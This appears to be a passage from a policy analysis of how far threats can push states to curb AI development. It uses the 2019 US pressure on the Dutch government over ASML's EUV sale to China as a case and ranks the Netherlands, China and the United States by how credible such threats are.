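Washington turned to talks and held at least four rounds. In June 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to stop the sale. ASML's licence expired unused on 30 June. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, American officials raised the sale again and gave him an intelligence report on the possible consequences of China getting the technology. Shortly after the visit, the Dutch government decided not to renew the licence, and ASML did not ship the $150 million machine.

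Alper and colleagues report persuasion and repeated pressure, but no threat of sanctions, so the public record doesn't show economic coercion. Van Gerven, in *ASML forced to put Chinese EUV order on hold after US pressure*, writes that Washington had no formal means of stopping ASML but could appeal to the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which governments coordinate exports of dual-use goods. This gave the Dutch a reason, independent of American power, to refuse the licence.

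Coercion may still have played a role, for three reasons. The Dutch had first approved the sale, so any security interest they shared with Washington had not been enough to stop it. The Commerce Department was considering lowering the 25 percent threshold, which could have let it block the machine without Dutch cooperation. And successful threats against allies often leave no public record, as Drezner found with Russia and South Korea. Dutch officials could have understood the risk without an explicit American threat.

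American pressure probably led the Dutch to act on an interest they already had, at a loss they could accept. ASML lost the sale of one machine but still expected its Chinese sales to grow in 2020, because it could keep shipping older equipment. The Dutch did not start the restriction themselves, which suggests they wanted it less than Washington did, but fear was probably not their only motive, because they did not loosen it when the pressure eased.

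Later disputes over older machines show where US and Dutch interests differ. The Dutch eventually restricted some deep-ultraviolet machines, which can't match EUV but can still make fairly advanced chips. Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026) reports that John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China Committee, asked the State Department to curb further sales in April 2026, seven years after the EUV decision. He warned that ASML planned to start shipping some of these machines to China as early as that autumn.

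A threat of severe sanctions against the Netherlands would be hard to believe, because Washington would delay the machines that Taiwanese factories use to make American chips if it withheld parts that ASML needed. But a coalition might not need severe sanctions, because refusing an export licence costs a government much less than abandoning a frontier model. If complying costs the Dutch 10 instead of 60 in the running example, they concede once they think the chance of sanctions is above 0.1. If they are also more likely to give way once sanctions begin, say with a chance of 0.5, the sender compares 0.5 × 100 + 10 = 60 with its cost of 40, and its threat is genuine.

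The United States would probably lead a threat against the Netherlands, since EU members can't easily impose trade sanctions on each other, and Taiwan and South Korea need ASML's machines. Speed would matter, because once a machine has reached its buyer, the Dutch could at most stop servicing it.

American pressure on the Netherlands may work less well than it did in 2019. Trump has since threatened the Netherlands and seven other countries with tariffs over Greenland. In Drezner's terms, the Dutch government used to expect few conflicts with Washington and now has reason to expect more, so it may worry that conceding on ASML will invite further demands.

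### How the three compare

Ranked by how likely a threat is to be believed and to win a useful concession over an AI violation, the Netherlands comes first, China second and the United States last:

| Producer | Most believable threat | Most it would probably concede | Fact that would most change the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Netherlands | Private American pressure, backed by limits on parts or technology | Refusing or withdrawing an export licence | Evidence that the Dutch government now sees Washington as a likely adversary |
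| 2. China | Tighter American limits on chips and rented computing power | Notification, incident reports and perhaps reciprocal inspections | A believable American offer to lift existing controls if China complies |
| 3. United States | Limited tariffs, or safety conditions on access to foreign markets | Testing and audits of American companies | Proof that Europe and Asia could replace American chips and models within months |

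The gap between the Netherlands and the other two is wide, mainly because the Dutch government can stop the sale that would be a violation. The gap would narrow if the Netherlands expected repeated American pressure, since each licence refusal would then look like the first of a series.

For small concessions, China ranks above the United States because it faces a sender that has already shown it will act. If asked to abandon a frontier project, both governments would probably refuse, and their ranking would hardly matter. The most important unknown for China is relief, because Washington has plenty of pressure to apply but has not said what would end it.

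Allies could hurt the United States, but the January dispute suggests that they would start with measures that do little harm to themselves. Those measures might deter a tariff or persuade a company to accept an audit, but are unlikely to stop a project that Washington thinks will secure its lead. If the allies had enough chips and models of their own, carrying out a larger threat would hurt them less, so the threat would be more believable. China would then probably drop to third, because American allies could make threats they were able to carry out against a government that is willing to listen in most disputes.
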